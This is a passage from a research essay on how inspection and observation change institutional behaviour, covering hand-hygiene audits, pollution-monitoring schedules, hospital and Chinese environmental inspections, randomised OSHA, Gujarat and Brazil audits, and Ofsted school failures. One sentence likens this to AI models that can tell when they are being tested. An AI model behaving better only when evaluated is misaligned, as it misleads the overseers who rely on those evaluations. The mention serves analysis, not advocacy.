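Some of the extra hand cleaning may have been for show. The system counted how often staff used the dispensers, so a nurse who used hand rub in front of an auditor but not before touching a patient would raise the count without protecting anyone.

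*Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens after the auditor leaves. Auditors spent an hour at a time at random places on two transplant wards while an electronic system logged hand cleaning throughout. The auditors affected staff for only a limited time.

The presence of an observer can greatly raise a hospital's official figures. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports that observers in a São Paulo intensive care unit saw staff clean their hands on 64.7% of the occasions when they should have, while an electronic system running at the same time recorded 70.6%. With no observer present, the system recorded 40.3%. The two methods gave roughly the same result when used together, so most of the gap must come from how staff behaved. Part of it could still be a difference between day and night, because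 the unobserved figure covers all 24 hours. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations* reports that sanitiser use in another intensive care unit fluctuated over the day with how shifts were organised and staffed.

Air pollution gives a cleaner test because the US government publishes the dates on which it measures pollution. Counties that exceed national limits on airborne particles face stricter rules for their factories and may lose federal money for roads. Measuring particles every day costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for every sixth day, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites use the six-day schedule, with dates it announces before the year begins.

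*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) compares monitored and unmonitored days using a satellite that passes over the whole country every morning, whether or not the monitors on the ground are running. The main comparison covers 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013.

| Site | Extra pollution on unmonitored days |
|---|---|
| Monitored one day in six | 1.6% |
| Monitored one day in three | Under 0.3%, not statistically significant |
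| Monitored every day | None detectable |
| One day in six, after the monitor closed | None detectable |
| One day in six, after a month above the annual limit | Over 7% |

Pollution was level across the five unmonitored days, dropped sharply on the sixth, when it was monitored, and returned to its earlier level the next day. This pattern repeated for 13 years. The average gap between monitored and unmonitored days was small, about the same as the gap between weekdays and weekends, but it was largest in the places and months where the readings mattered most. In those months, if pollution at ground level changed by the same percentage as in the satellite measure, the true average would have been about 15.3 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre when a monitor recorded 14.5. The limit was 15, though it applied to a three-year average.

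Few individual factories would know last month's readings or gain much by acting alone, so Zou suspected that local governments had helped to coordinate the cuts. Local governments were 10% more likely on monitored days to issue a public air quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. That amounts to about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. This seems too few to explain the whole gap, but it is direct evidence that some officials were acting with the monitoring schedule in mind.

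Results from sites monitored one day in three suggest that doubling the frequency of checks removes most of the problem. Zou was cautious about this because those sites that were far from any daily monitor still showed a significant response.

A government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 stopped EPA inspections for 35 days. According to E&E News's *Coal pollution rose in last shutdown as EPA inspections stopped*, the economist Khanna studied nearly 200 US coal plants and found that particle pollution rose to 15 to 19% above average during the shutdown. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not rise substantially. US coal plants generally have to meter those two gases continuously, so their operators may have expected the EPA to notice an increase once its staff came back. That would fit Zou's finding of no gap at sites with daily monitoring.

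### A week of closer attention in hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, sends inspectors without warning every 18 to 36 months for about a week. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation, and staff know at once that the inspectors have arrived. In a 2017 study, Barnett, Olenski and Jena used Medicare records for 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 to compare outcomes for patients admitted during an inspection with those for patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after.

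Of the patients admitted in ordinary weeks, 7.21% died within 30 days, compared with 7.03% of those admitted in inspection weeks. After allowing for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated the reduction at 0.12 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.22. Across the roughly 245,000 admissions in inspection weeks, that is about 290 fewer deaths, though the true number could be as low as 25 or as high as 540. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rate was 6.41% in ordinary weeks and 5.93% in inspection weeks.

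The researchers also reassigned the inspection dates at random 1,000 times and calculated the difference in deaths for each set of false dates. The real difference was larger than 99.5% of the false ones, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Hospitals did not admit fewer patients during inspections or keep them for a different length of time, which counts against the idea that they kept risky patients away.

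The reason for the lower death rate is unclear. Miller reports in *Under Scrutiny*, written for Harvard Medical School, that hospital infections, pressure sores and most of the other safety measures that inspectors look at did not change. The researchers suggested that doctors and nurses were more alert when they knew someone was watching. Jena had thought it quite possible that the distraction of an inspection would make care worse.

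AcademyHealth, a US organisation for health researchers, pointed out that the effect was small and might be statistically significant only because the database was so large. The study also covered only Medicare patients, whose average age was about 73. These doubts are reasonable, and the lack of any visible mechanism adds to them.

The gain in patient survival did not last. According to Miller, it faded soon after the inspectors left, and the three weeks on either side of the visit limit how long that can have taken. The comparison also slightly favours this conclusion, because the researchers counted the three weeks after the visit as ordinary. Any improvement that lasted through them would have lowered the ordinary death rate and made the inspection's effect look smaller.

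### Pollution after China's inspectors left

The best evidence on how quickly conduct slips back after an inspection comes from China. Between December 2015 and the end of 2017, the central government sent environmental inspectors to every mainland province in five rounds. Each team stayed for about a month, visited firms unannounced and took complaints from the public. Firms had good reason to fear the visits, because the campaign punished over 29,000 companies, imposed fines totalling 1.4 billion yuan and held almost 18,000 officials to account.

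Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, examined weekly sulphur dioxide readings from the air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants. They compared plants in cities under inspection with plants in other cities at the same time, most of which were still awaiting inspection. Sulphur dioxide was about a quarter lower while inspectors were in the province. City averages had already begun to fall in the six weeks before the inspectors arrived, when provincial governments could have learned that they were next.

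About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas but cost money to run. Karplus and Wu estimated from nitrogen oxide readings that the plants' electricity output fell by only 3 to 7%. That was too little to explain the cleaner air, so they concluded that plants must have switched their scrubbers on.

After the inspectors left, sulphur dioxide rose again. In the raw city averages, the gap between inspected and uninspected cities had closed about eight weeks after the visit. In Karplus and Wu's estimates for power plants, which adjust for season and other differences, sulphur dioxide returned to its earlier level after 24 to 36 weeks. For nearly six months the plants also produced 3 to 6% more electricity than before, apparently to make up for production they had postponed. Plants that answered to provincial or national authorities went back to polluting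 sooner than those that answered to the city, whose officials were still there and could cause them trouble.

In the version that Karplus and Wu published in 2023, concentrations fell by 25 to 52% during inspections, a wider range than in the earlier version, and then reverted by 54 to 62% on average. If the reversion is a share of the original fall, more than a third of the gain survived for as long as the study followed the plants. Most of the improvement disappeared in both versions, but the later figures allow for a larger residual effect.

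Other researchers have reached conflicting results on the same inspections. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found that the first round's benefits persisted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and larger particles (PM10). *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports falls in particles and carbon monoxide but no significant fall in sulphur dioxide. Differences in method probably explain some of this disagreement. The "Miracle Drug" study used a regression discontinuity, which looks for a sudden jump at a chosen date. If plants start cleaning up several weeks before inspectors arrive, there may be little jump on the day itself. City air also contains pollution from many sources besides power plants, and some of those sources may have changed for longer.

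Firms did not know at first whether the government would repeat the inspections. It later announced that it would, and the second round had weaker effects. Wu (2023), a doctoral thesis, attributed this to plants learning how serious the campaign was, though the effect may have lasted longer because the central government closely watched the plants that outranked their cities. Where air pollution had returned to its old level after the first inspection, people sent in fewer complaints about air during the second. An inspection whose results fade may therefore make people less likely to report pollution to the next one.

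### What a presence effect can and cannot show

After inspections, conduct slipped back at very different speeds. Hand cleaning was higher only while an auditor was in sight, and US particle pollution returned to normal the next day. Hospital death rates rose again within weeks, while Chinese power plants took two to nine months to slip back. This is partly because some changes are easier to reverse: staff can stop using hand rub without deciding to, but a plant manager has to switch a scrubber off and hope that no official notices. Expectations also explain part of the difference, since everyone can see from a published calendar when it is safe to relax, while Chinese firms had to guess whether the inspectors were gone.

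These results show that an institution can do better with what it already has. A plant with an idle scrubber, for example, already has the means to cut its pollution. But one good week does not prove that an institution could keep it up all year. Some of China's cleaner air came from postponing production, which plants cannot do forever, and staff who work extra hours for an inspection will eventually need to rest. In the US, Zou found no sign that pollution was shifted from monitored to unmonitored days, since pollution on unmonitored days hardly changed when a monitor closed.

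A presence effect also means that anyone who relies on inspectors' observations will overrate the institution. Relying on observers, the São Paulo unit would have reported hand cleaning about 25 points above its unobserved rate. Evaluators have the same worry about AI models that can tell when someone is testing them. Existing data can reveal the gap without more inspectors, as when Zou used satellite data that NASA was already collecting for other purposes.

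The comparison usually misses any change that begins before the visit and lasts. Suppose that 8% of patients would die within 30 days without inspections, and that years of preparing for surprise visits have lowered this to 7.2%. In the week of a visit it falls to 7%. The comparison would measure the last 0.2 points and miss the other 0.8, which would be most of the benefit. This is possible, since US hospitals now train their staff to be ready for a survey at any time. But suppose instead that the training takes staff time away from patients, and that the death rate without inspections would be 6.8%. The comparison would still find a benefit of 0.2 points, although the inspections as a whole would be increasing deaths.

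Two of the studies go slightly beyond comparing inspected and uninspected days. Zou followed 490 places where a monitor shut down. If running a monitor one day in six had made local factories cleaner in general, pollution should have risen on all days after it closed. It rose on the days when the monitor would have run and hardly changed on the rest, so the monitor seems to have had little effect on days when it was off. But we can't tell from the closures what the national limits achieved, because those applied to every county both before and after.

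Karplus and Wu compared inspected cities with others, so they could detect a change that outlasted the visit. But some plants in the comparison cities also reduced their emissions when inspections began elsewhere. If the inspections deterred those plants too, the comparison would underestimate how much the inspected cities improved.

### Prisons and detention centres

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this kind for a prison, police station or immigration detention centre. The evidence from custody consists of single incidents, such as the rat-infested storeroom at Wormwood Scrubs that staff cleared once inspectors complained. Applying estimates from hospitals or power plants to custody would be unwise. Prison officers control what happens behind locked doors much more completely than nurses control what happens in a hallway, which could make the presence effect larger. But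 a prison without enough officers to unlock its wings cannot unlock them during an inspection either, so the effect in such a prison might be close to zero.

The comparison would be easy to attempt in England and Wales, where the Inspectorate's reports give the dates of each visit. Finding a trustworthy daily record is harder. Officers themselves write the reports on assaults and the use of force, and they may fill them in more carefully when inspectors are in the building, so recorded force could rise in a week when officers used less of it. Electronic logs of cell bells and door openings would be better, in prisons that have them.

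Suicides are too rare to compare between inspection weeks and other weeks. At the rate the Ombudsman reported, and with perhaps 40 full inspections a year, there would be only about one suicide in an inspection week every two years by chance alone. Assaults are more promising. If a typical prison recorded five a week, there would be about 200 a year in inspection weeks, and random variation would hide any change smaller than about 14%. With five years of inspections, the smallest detectable change would fall to about 6%, still much larger than the 1.5% difference in deaths that Barnett and colleagues could detect with over a million patients.

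Video could provide a better record than either. Police in Georgia now keep footage from their stations for about a month, after monitors asked them to. Monitors who came back two weeks after a visit could watch footage from the days before, during and after it. Officers would know that the cameras were running but not which days monitors would watch. However, an officer could still hit someone out of the camera's view.

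## Experiments that assign inspections at random

Regulators in the United States, India and Brazil have sometimes drawn lots to decide whom to inspect. Chance then spreads good and bad institutions across the inspected and uninspected groups, so inspectors no longer go mostly to the bad ones. A lottery also deals with regression to the mean, because luck is expected to help both groups equally. Suppose the minister in the earlier example had drawn lots among the worst ten prisons and sent special inspectors to five of them. Both sets of five would be expected to gain 17 points by luck. If the inspections lowered quality by 5 points, the inspected prisons would be expected to gain only 12, compared with 17 for the others. With only five prisons in each group, luck could easily hide that difference, so researchers need lotteries with hundreds of sites.

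Assigning inspections at random doesn't fix a flawed measure of their effects. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to keep a log of injuries, and its inspectors often tell them to keep it more carefully. An inspection can therefore raise the number of recorded injuries even as the workplace gets safer. Levine (2012), an economist at Berkeley, gave an example in testimony to Congress. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the biggest manufacturers then reported more than twice as many injuries per worker as before.

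### Workplace safety in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency had not inspected. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees. The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of employers' injury logs, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file or withhold a claim.

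After an inspection, firms had 9.4% fewer injuries a year than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The average cost of an injury was therefore about 18% lower. Serious injuries may have declined more than minor ones, but a few very expensive claims can also shift total costs, so the 9.4% figure is more reliable.

Levine told Congress that the decline lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. The hospital staff, by contrast, cleaned their hands more often only while an auditor was in sight. The difference may be partly due to what the inspectors changed. A guard bolted onto a machine keeps protecting people after the inspector leaves, without anyone having to decide each day to keep it there. Levine also suggested that inspectors gave employers information or made them more aware of safety, but his data could not separate these explanations.

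The US Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate, because a lottery selected the inspected firms but not the comparison firms. The researchers had no list of the firms in the draw, so they picked uninspected firms from the same industry and region with a similar number of employees. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited, so the comparison group might have included a few that the lottery chose but inspectors skipped. Injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias unlikely.

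Levine and his colleagues found no sign of the job losses that critics had long blamed on OSHA, and slightly fewer of the inspected firms had closed by 2006 (4.4%, against 5.6% of the others). But the estimates for some business outcomes were imprecise. The plausible range for sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so a moderate loss for some employers remains possible.

Levine estimated that if every state and federal inspection were as useful as these, they would save employers and workers as much as $22 billion a year. This is a large extrapolation because it applies the 26% figure to all inspections, and about half of them follow a complaint or an accident, a type the study did not cover.

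### A larger lottery across 29 states

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that avoided the weakness in the Californian comparison, because OSHA had kept the lists. Each year the agency ranked workplaces by injury rate and put roughly the worst 3,500 on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary one. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its primary list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. An office that finished its primary list went on to the secondary list in the same way. Employers did not learn that they were on a list until an inspector arrived.

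Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the foundation that paid for the research, covers 13,251 workplaces listed between 2001 and 2010. Workplaces chosen by lottery for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries (those that kept someone off work) than workplaces not chosen, over the year of the inspection and the three years after it. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. The foundation therefore called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence.

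The published estimate is three times as large. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reported that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. Much of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The 3% compares workplaces that the lottery selected with those it did not, whether or not an inspector ever came. By the fourth year after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the selected workplaces and 28% of the others, according to the paper's appendix. The lottery therefore changed whether a visit took place at only about half of the sites, and dividing 3% by a half gives roughly 6% per inspection. The longer follow-up and the estimation method presumably account for the rest.

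An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. The foundation cautiously estimates that each one prevented 0.8 serious injuries, so OSHA spent a little over $4,000 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

This study had to rely on injuries that employers reported to OSHA themselves. After an inspection, an employer might report more injuries because it had learned to keep better records, or fewer because it hoped to avoid another inspection. Johnson and colleagues focused on injuries that caused absence from work, which employers are less likely to misreport. They also noted that OSHA audits a sample of the reports and fines employers heavily for false ones. Some bias could remain, and its direction is unknown.

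The researchers also used the data to estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where the most injuries were expected would have done nearly as well, and an inspectorate could identify those from ordinary records without first running an experiment.

### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

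The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Until researchers intervened, every factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At that price, auditors often could not have taken all the readings they reported. Regulators, auditors and factories told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

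*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them under new audit rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without notice and usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these checks would happen but not where. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the engineers', and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

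Near the end of the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors were not expecting the checks. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit, across all pollutants.

| Plants | Auditors' reports | Back-checks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New rules | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings of soot and dust from boilers were between 75% and 100% of the limit. The engineers found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Some of the engineers' readings were also far lower than the auditors had reported, which suggests that the auditors mostly made up plausible figures without measuring anything.

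Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. They reported truthfully much more often at the plants where the central fund paid them, so the reform did not succeed simply by attracting more honest firms. It also didn't work by making auditors richer, since a firm could have spent the extra money on better measurements at every plant it audited.

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant under the new rules got all four. There is some evidence that the bonus had an effect, since auditors' reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began, and did not jump similarly at plants under the old rules. The researchers doubted that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have kept the extra money or passed it back to the factory. Random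 assignment alone would also have had little effect if the fee had stayed too low to cover the measurements.

In a survey about six months after the last audit visits, the plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less. The dirtiest plants accounted for almost all of the reduction, most of which was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, so most plants that had been slightly over the limit stayed over it.

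The Board's penalties explain this pattern. When its inspectors found a plant less than 50% over the limit, the Board ordered or threatened closure, or had the power cut off, in under 10% of cases. For plants at more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%. Honest audits therefore frightened only the owners of plants far enough over the limit to expect punishment. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the experiment might have achieved nothing.

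The size of the improvement is less certain than its existence. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping their most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argued against capping because those plants had long records of violations. They also estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but warned that these numbers were far from definitive.

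The results also do not show that the gain would last. The Board had received the auditors' final reports by about February 2011, and the survey took place between April and July, when owners could still have been waiting to see whether the Board would act. The researchers thought the effect might weaken over time, for instance if the engineers who checked the auditors began to collude with them.

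Duflo and colleagues knew of no other third-party audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly. American immigration detention was slightly different because the agency responsible for detention, rather than the facility, paid the private inspectors. But the agency also needed somewhere to hold people, which may have given the inspectors a reason to be lenient. The government's inspector general caught what they had missed, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but only the Gujarat auditors were paid less after a bad back-check.

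### Doubling the visits in Gujarat

The Board also sends its own inspectors to factories. During the audit experiment, the same researchers tested whether more of these visits would reduce pollution. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen group of plants and required the Board to allocate the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than the others.

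In an earlier version of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) reported that the chosen plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the pollution rules. The programme would have looked successful to the Board if it had been judged by visits and citations.

The researchers' explanation is that the extra inspections went to the wrong plants. When the Board chooses where to inspect, it visits half of the plants less than once a year, but may visit those it expects to be the dirtiest ten times. The plants likely to suffer a serious penalty were therefore already being inspected often. The random visits went mostly to ordinary plants, where inspectors found ordinary violations that the Board seldom punished severely. In the 2014 version, the researchers estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost a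 plant about half as much as the average inspection elsewhere.

The deterrence condition leads to the same conclusion. Suppose closure costs any plant 100 units, and a visit leads to closure 10% of the time at a plant slightly over the limit and 70% of the time at an extreme polluter. One more visit then adds 10 units of expected cost at the first plant and 70 at the second. If cleaning up costs 30 units, the visit changes only the second plant's behaviour. Two extra visits would add 20 units at the first plant, still less than the cost of cleaning up.

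The two experiments can fairly be compared because they took place under the same regulator in the same years, and the researchers randomly assigned extra visits separately within each audit group. Paying auditors differently changed both the reports and the pollution, while more visits changed mainly the paperwork. The auditors in the first experiment didn't target the worst plants either, but they visited every plant in their group and measured its pollution properly, which was bound to expose the extreme polluters. Duflo and colleagues found in 2018 that the Board had poor information about pollution, despite its success in targeting, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

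Assigning visits at random made the experiment credible, but it also made the inspections less effective. In simulations using a model of how the Board and the plants behave, inspections the Board assigned for itself reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The disappointing result therefore applies to extra visits assigned without regard to risk, not to inspections in general. This gives HM Inspectorate of Prisons a good reason to keep scheduling by risk, even though doing so makes the effect of its inspections harder to measure. The factor of three depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the experiment.

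### Brazil's municipal audit lottery

Brazil's federal government has used a lottery to choose which municipalities to audit for their spending of federal money. Because the lottery sometimes picked the same municipality again, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) compares the corruption auditors found in municipalities that had been audited before with what they found in those that had not. The lottery decided which municipalities had the earlier audit, so the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

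This design solves a recurring problem in the evidence on custodial institutions, where inspectors find more when they look harder. In Brazil, federal auditors examined both groups under the same programme, so the difference should not have come from more thorough scrutiny of one group. *Do audits help fight corruption in Brazil?* (Varella, 2020) gives the sample as 2,241 audits in 1,949 municipalities, so at least 292 were repeat audits. J-PAL, a research network that runs and promotes randomised evaluations, dates the study's data to 2006–2013.

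An earlier audit reduced later corruption by 8% and made later legal action 20% more likely. If auditors would have found 50 cases of corruption in a group of towns on a first visit, they would have found about 46 in similar towns that had been audited before. The reduction is modest, but it is a residual effect in the strict sense because the earlier audit had already ended.

A mayor could have responded to the first audit by becoming more honest or by learning what auditors look for, which would be ritual compliance. Either response would reduce the corruption that auditors found. The rise in legal action makes ritual compliance alone less likely, since it gave mayors a real reason to fear being caught. But the audit results can't rule it out, because the auditors measured the corruption themselves. The Gujarat study gives stronger evidence on this point because engineers who had no part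 in the audits measured the pollution.

Avis and colleagues estimated that audits reduced corruption mostly by increasing the perceived threat of consequences other than losing an election, such as prosecution. The threat of being voted out after a bad report accounted for less of the reduction. This split comes from a model of how politicians weigh the rewards and risks of corruption, so it is less certain than the 8% estimate, but it agrees with the evidence from Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants cleaned up because they risked losing their electricity.

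The comparison leaves out the effect of the threat of an audit, which could be large. Every municipality in the lottery knew that it might be next, and this could have restrained mayors whose towns were never picked. The 8% is the extra effect of having been audited, on top of whatever the threat achieved everywhere. Levine made the same reservation about California, where firms that were not inspected still could have been. Measuring the whole effect would require some places that knew they could never be inspected, and few governments would agree to that. Puerto Rico offers a natural experiment instead of a lottery, because the authorities there audited towns on a set timetable.

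### Two studies in health care

Hospitals run thousands of randomised trials of treatments but have hardly ever tested inspection this way. In *External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes*, Flodgren, Gonçalves‐Bradley and Pomey (2016) searched for studies on behalf of Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They found only two that met their criteria, even though they also accepted non-randomised trials, comparisons of inspected and uninspected organisations before and after inspection, and studies that tracked an outcome over many points in time.

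The two studies came from South Africa and the United Kingdom. According to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which condenses systematic reviews for policymakers, one measured patients' satisfaction and adherence to standards in areas such as medical records and patient education. The other measured the rate of infections that patients caught in hospital. These outcomes are so different that the results could hardly be combined. Cochrane concluded that it was unclear whether inspection improved professional practice or patients' health, and that there was little information about patients.

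The 2016 review found two studies, the same number as the 2011 review it updated. Barnett and colleagues' comparison of death rates during hospital inspections, published in 2017, covered a single week of inspection, so it does not show whether hospitals were better a year later.

Two studies could miss a real benefit, so "unclear" does not mean that inspection fails. A benefit would be especially easy to miss if it were as small as the 3% in the first analysis of the American workplace lottery, which needed more than 13,000 sites to reach even borderline statistical significance. A country with a few hundred hospitals cannot easily assemble a sample that large, and hospitals also change for many reasons at once.

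### Could prisons be inspected by lottery?

None of these experiments took place in a prison or detention centre, and their results don't transfer easily to those settings. OSHA can fine an employer, the Gujarat board can have a factory's power cut off, and Brazilian audits can end in court. HM Inspectorate of Prisons can do none of this. The experiments suggest that inspection improves conduct when a bad finding is likely to lead to a penalty, so they are only weak evidence about an inspectorate that relies on publicity and persuasion.

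A custodial inspectorate could still run a fair test by using two lists, as OSHA did. It could always return to the worst prisons, such as those with an Urgent Notification, and choose at random from the next-worst for the remaining follow-up reviews. The Inspectorate would still carry out as many reviews as its staff allow, which is already only 15 to 20 a year.

Suppose that 30 prisons a year entered the draw and half received a review, giving 75 prisons in each group after five years. At the next unannounced inspection, inspectors who did not know which prisons had been reviewed could record the share of the original concerns each had addressed. Because reviews are public, the inspectors might find out which prisons had received one, so it would help to use outcomes from other records too. If the share addressed typically varied by about 20 percentage points between prisons, the study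 could reliably detect a difference of about nine points between the groups.

The timing of a trial's final measurement would matter. Most of the progress that inspectors credited at Pentonville's 2023 review was missing at the next full inspection, so a trial that ended with the review would have counted gains that did not last. A trial that continued until the full inspection would have excluded those gains and also shown how many concerns similar prisons addressed without a review.

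## Natural experiments and before-and-after studies

Inspectorates rarely choose institutions at random, so most studies of lasting effects rely on a rule, timetable or accident that exposed one institution to inspection but not a similar one. Researchers use three main designs to make these comparisons.

In a cut-off design, researchers compare institutions just above and just below a pass mark. A school that narrowly failed its inspection is probably much like one that narrowly passed, so any later difference between them is probably due to failing. The finding may not hold for schools that failed badly.

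In a staggered roll-out, inspectors reach different places at different times, and places not yet inspected serve as the comparison group. Once every place has been inspected, no comparison group is left, so the design measures short-term effects better than lasting ones.

In an interrupted time series, researchers take many measurements before and after an inspection and check whether the level or the trend changed at that time. Suppose a hospital records 50, 48, 46, 44, 42 and 40 falls in the six months before an inspection, and 39, 38, 37, 36, 35 and 34 in the six months after. Improvement slowed after the inspection, because if the earlier trend had continued, the average would have been 33 falls a month instead of 36.5. A researcher who compared only the averages before and after would find a 19% drop and credit the inspectors.

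### Schools that pass and schools that fail

Ofsted publishes a grade for every English school it visits. In the years these studies cover, a school failed if it received the lowest of four grades. About 6% of schools failed between September 2006 and July 2009. Three-quarters of those received a Notice to Improve, which meant further inspections. The rest went into special measures, and their head teachers and governors could lose their posts.

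For the average school, inspection seems to do little for exam results. According to the summary in Allen and Burgess's *How should we treat under-performing schools?* (2012), Rosenthal's *Do school inspections improve school quality?* (2004) found that results at secondary schools fell in the year of the visit and did not improve afterwards. Rosenthal's working paper, *The cost of regulation in education*, describes the fall as small but statistically significant. John Dunford, who led the association of secondary heads, blamed the preparation, which can distract a school from teaching, and the exhaustion that follows (Tes, *Ofsted makes results worse*). Schools once had more than two months to prepare, and before 2005 a large team stayed for a week. Ofsted later cut the notice to at most two working days and the visit to about two days, so the distraction has probably shrunk.

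Rosenthal's average also hides any effect on the few schools that fail. If 6% of schools fail and failing raises each one's results by 0.1 standard deviations, while the others don't change, the average gain is 0.006 standard deviations, which is too small to detect.

Regression to the mean makes the effect of failing an inspection hard to measure, since many schools fail just after a bad year. Hussain (2013), in *The School Inspector Calls*, avoided this problem by comparing primary schools that all failed in the same school year. Pupils aged 11 sit national tests in the second week of May. A school that fails in the autumn has up to eight months to respond before the tests, while pupils at a school that fails in June have already sat them. Inspectors had the same past results in both cases because the new ones came out only in mid-July, so bad luck should have contributed equally to both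 sets of failures.

Schools that failed an inspection in the autumn scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in maths and 0.07 to 0.09 higher in English. Hussain equates these differences to between a third and a half of a year's teaching.

Hussain checked whether schools had achieved the gains by gaming the tests. Adjusting for pupils' characteristics barely changed the estimates, which suggests that schools had not kept weak pupils out of the tests. Schools also don't seem to have concentrated on pupils close to the government's target grade, since the quarter of pupils with the weakest earlier results gained the most (0.20 in maths and 0.14 in English). Three years after leaving primary school, pupils still scored 0.05 standard deviations higher, about half the original gain. Test score gains tend to fade even when nobody has an incentive to inflate them, so losing half is not strong evidence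 of cramming. *Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain 2015), the full academic paper, also reports no evidence of gaming.

Those pupils had left the school by then, so their scores show that they kept some of what they learned, not that the school went on teaching better. Hussain's comparison could not test whether it did, because the schools that failed in June also started to respond the following September, leaving no comparison group.

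Allen and Burgess followed schools on either side of the cut-off between failing and passing an Ofsted inspection. Ofsted gave no overall mark, so they built one from the inspectors' grades on 19 to 65 detailed criteria, depending on the year. Their preferred comparison was between 200 secondary schools that had only just failed and 200 that had only just passed. They compared each pupil's best eight results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.

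Two years after inspection, schools that failed had improved by about 0.10 standard deviations relative to those that passed, equivalent to one extra grade in one or two of a pupil's eight subjects. The gain was about half as large after one year, which makes sense because GCSE courses last two years. The two-year gain lasted through the third and fourth years. Pupils who took their exams four years after the inspection were about 12 when it took place, so the improvement was not confined to one year group.

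The size of the gain is less certain. Exam results had typically been falling for two or three years before the inspection, so measuring from the year just before the visit makes the gain look larger. Measured against each school's average over the whole period, the gain was only 0.03 to 0.06. The estimates also became too imprecise to be statistically significant when Allen and Burgess kept only the 100 schools closest to the pass mark on each side. They found no effect when they used a false pass mark or a false inspection date, which supports the view that failing the inspection caused at least part of the gain.

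This is not purely a residual effect, because a school with a Notice to Improve had a monitoring visit six to eight months after its report appeared and a full inspection about a year after the notice. Still, the gain outlasted that closer attention by two or three years.

FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school data, found that many schools that Ofsted judged harshly later improved a great deal. It doubted that the judgements caused this, because results also improved in exams that pupils sat within months of the visit. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. This doubt applies less to Hussain's study and to Allen and Burgess's, which compared schools with similar earlier results. Hussain's results also suggest that a few months may be enough for a primary school to improve, even if that is too short for a secondary school in the middle of a two-year course.

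In primary schools the weakest pupils gained most, but in secondary schools the gains were larger among middling and strong pupils. Part of the explanation may be that secondary schools concentrated on pupils who could reach five good grades, the measure in the published league tables. This can't be the whole explanation, because the strongest pupils gained the most, and most of them would have reached five good grades anyway.

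Exam results can also change because parents react to news about a school. Greaves, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Parental Responses to Information About School Quality*, found that parents who received good news helped their children less at home. Children whose families heard this news early in the school year did worse in their GCSEs than those whose families heard it later. If bad news makes parents help more, some of the improvement after a failed inspection comes from that help, and exam results overstate how much the school changed.

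### Hospitals

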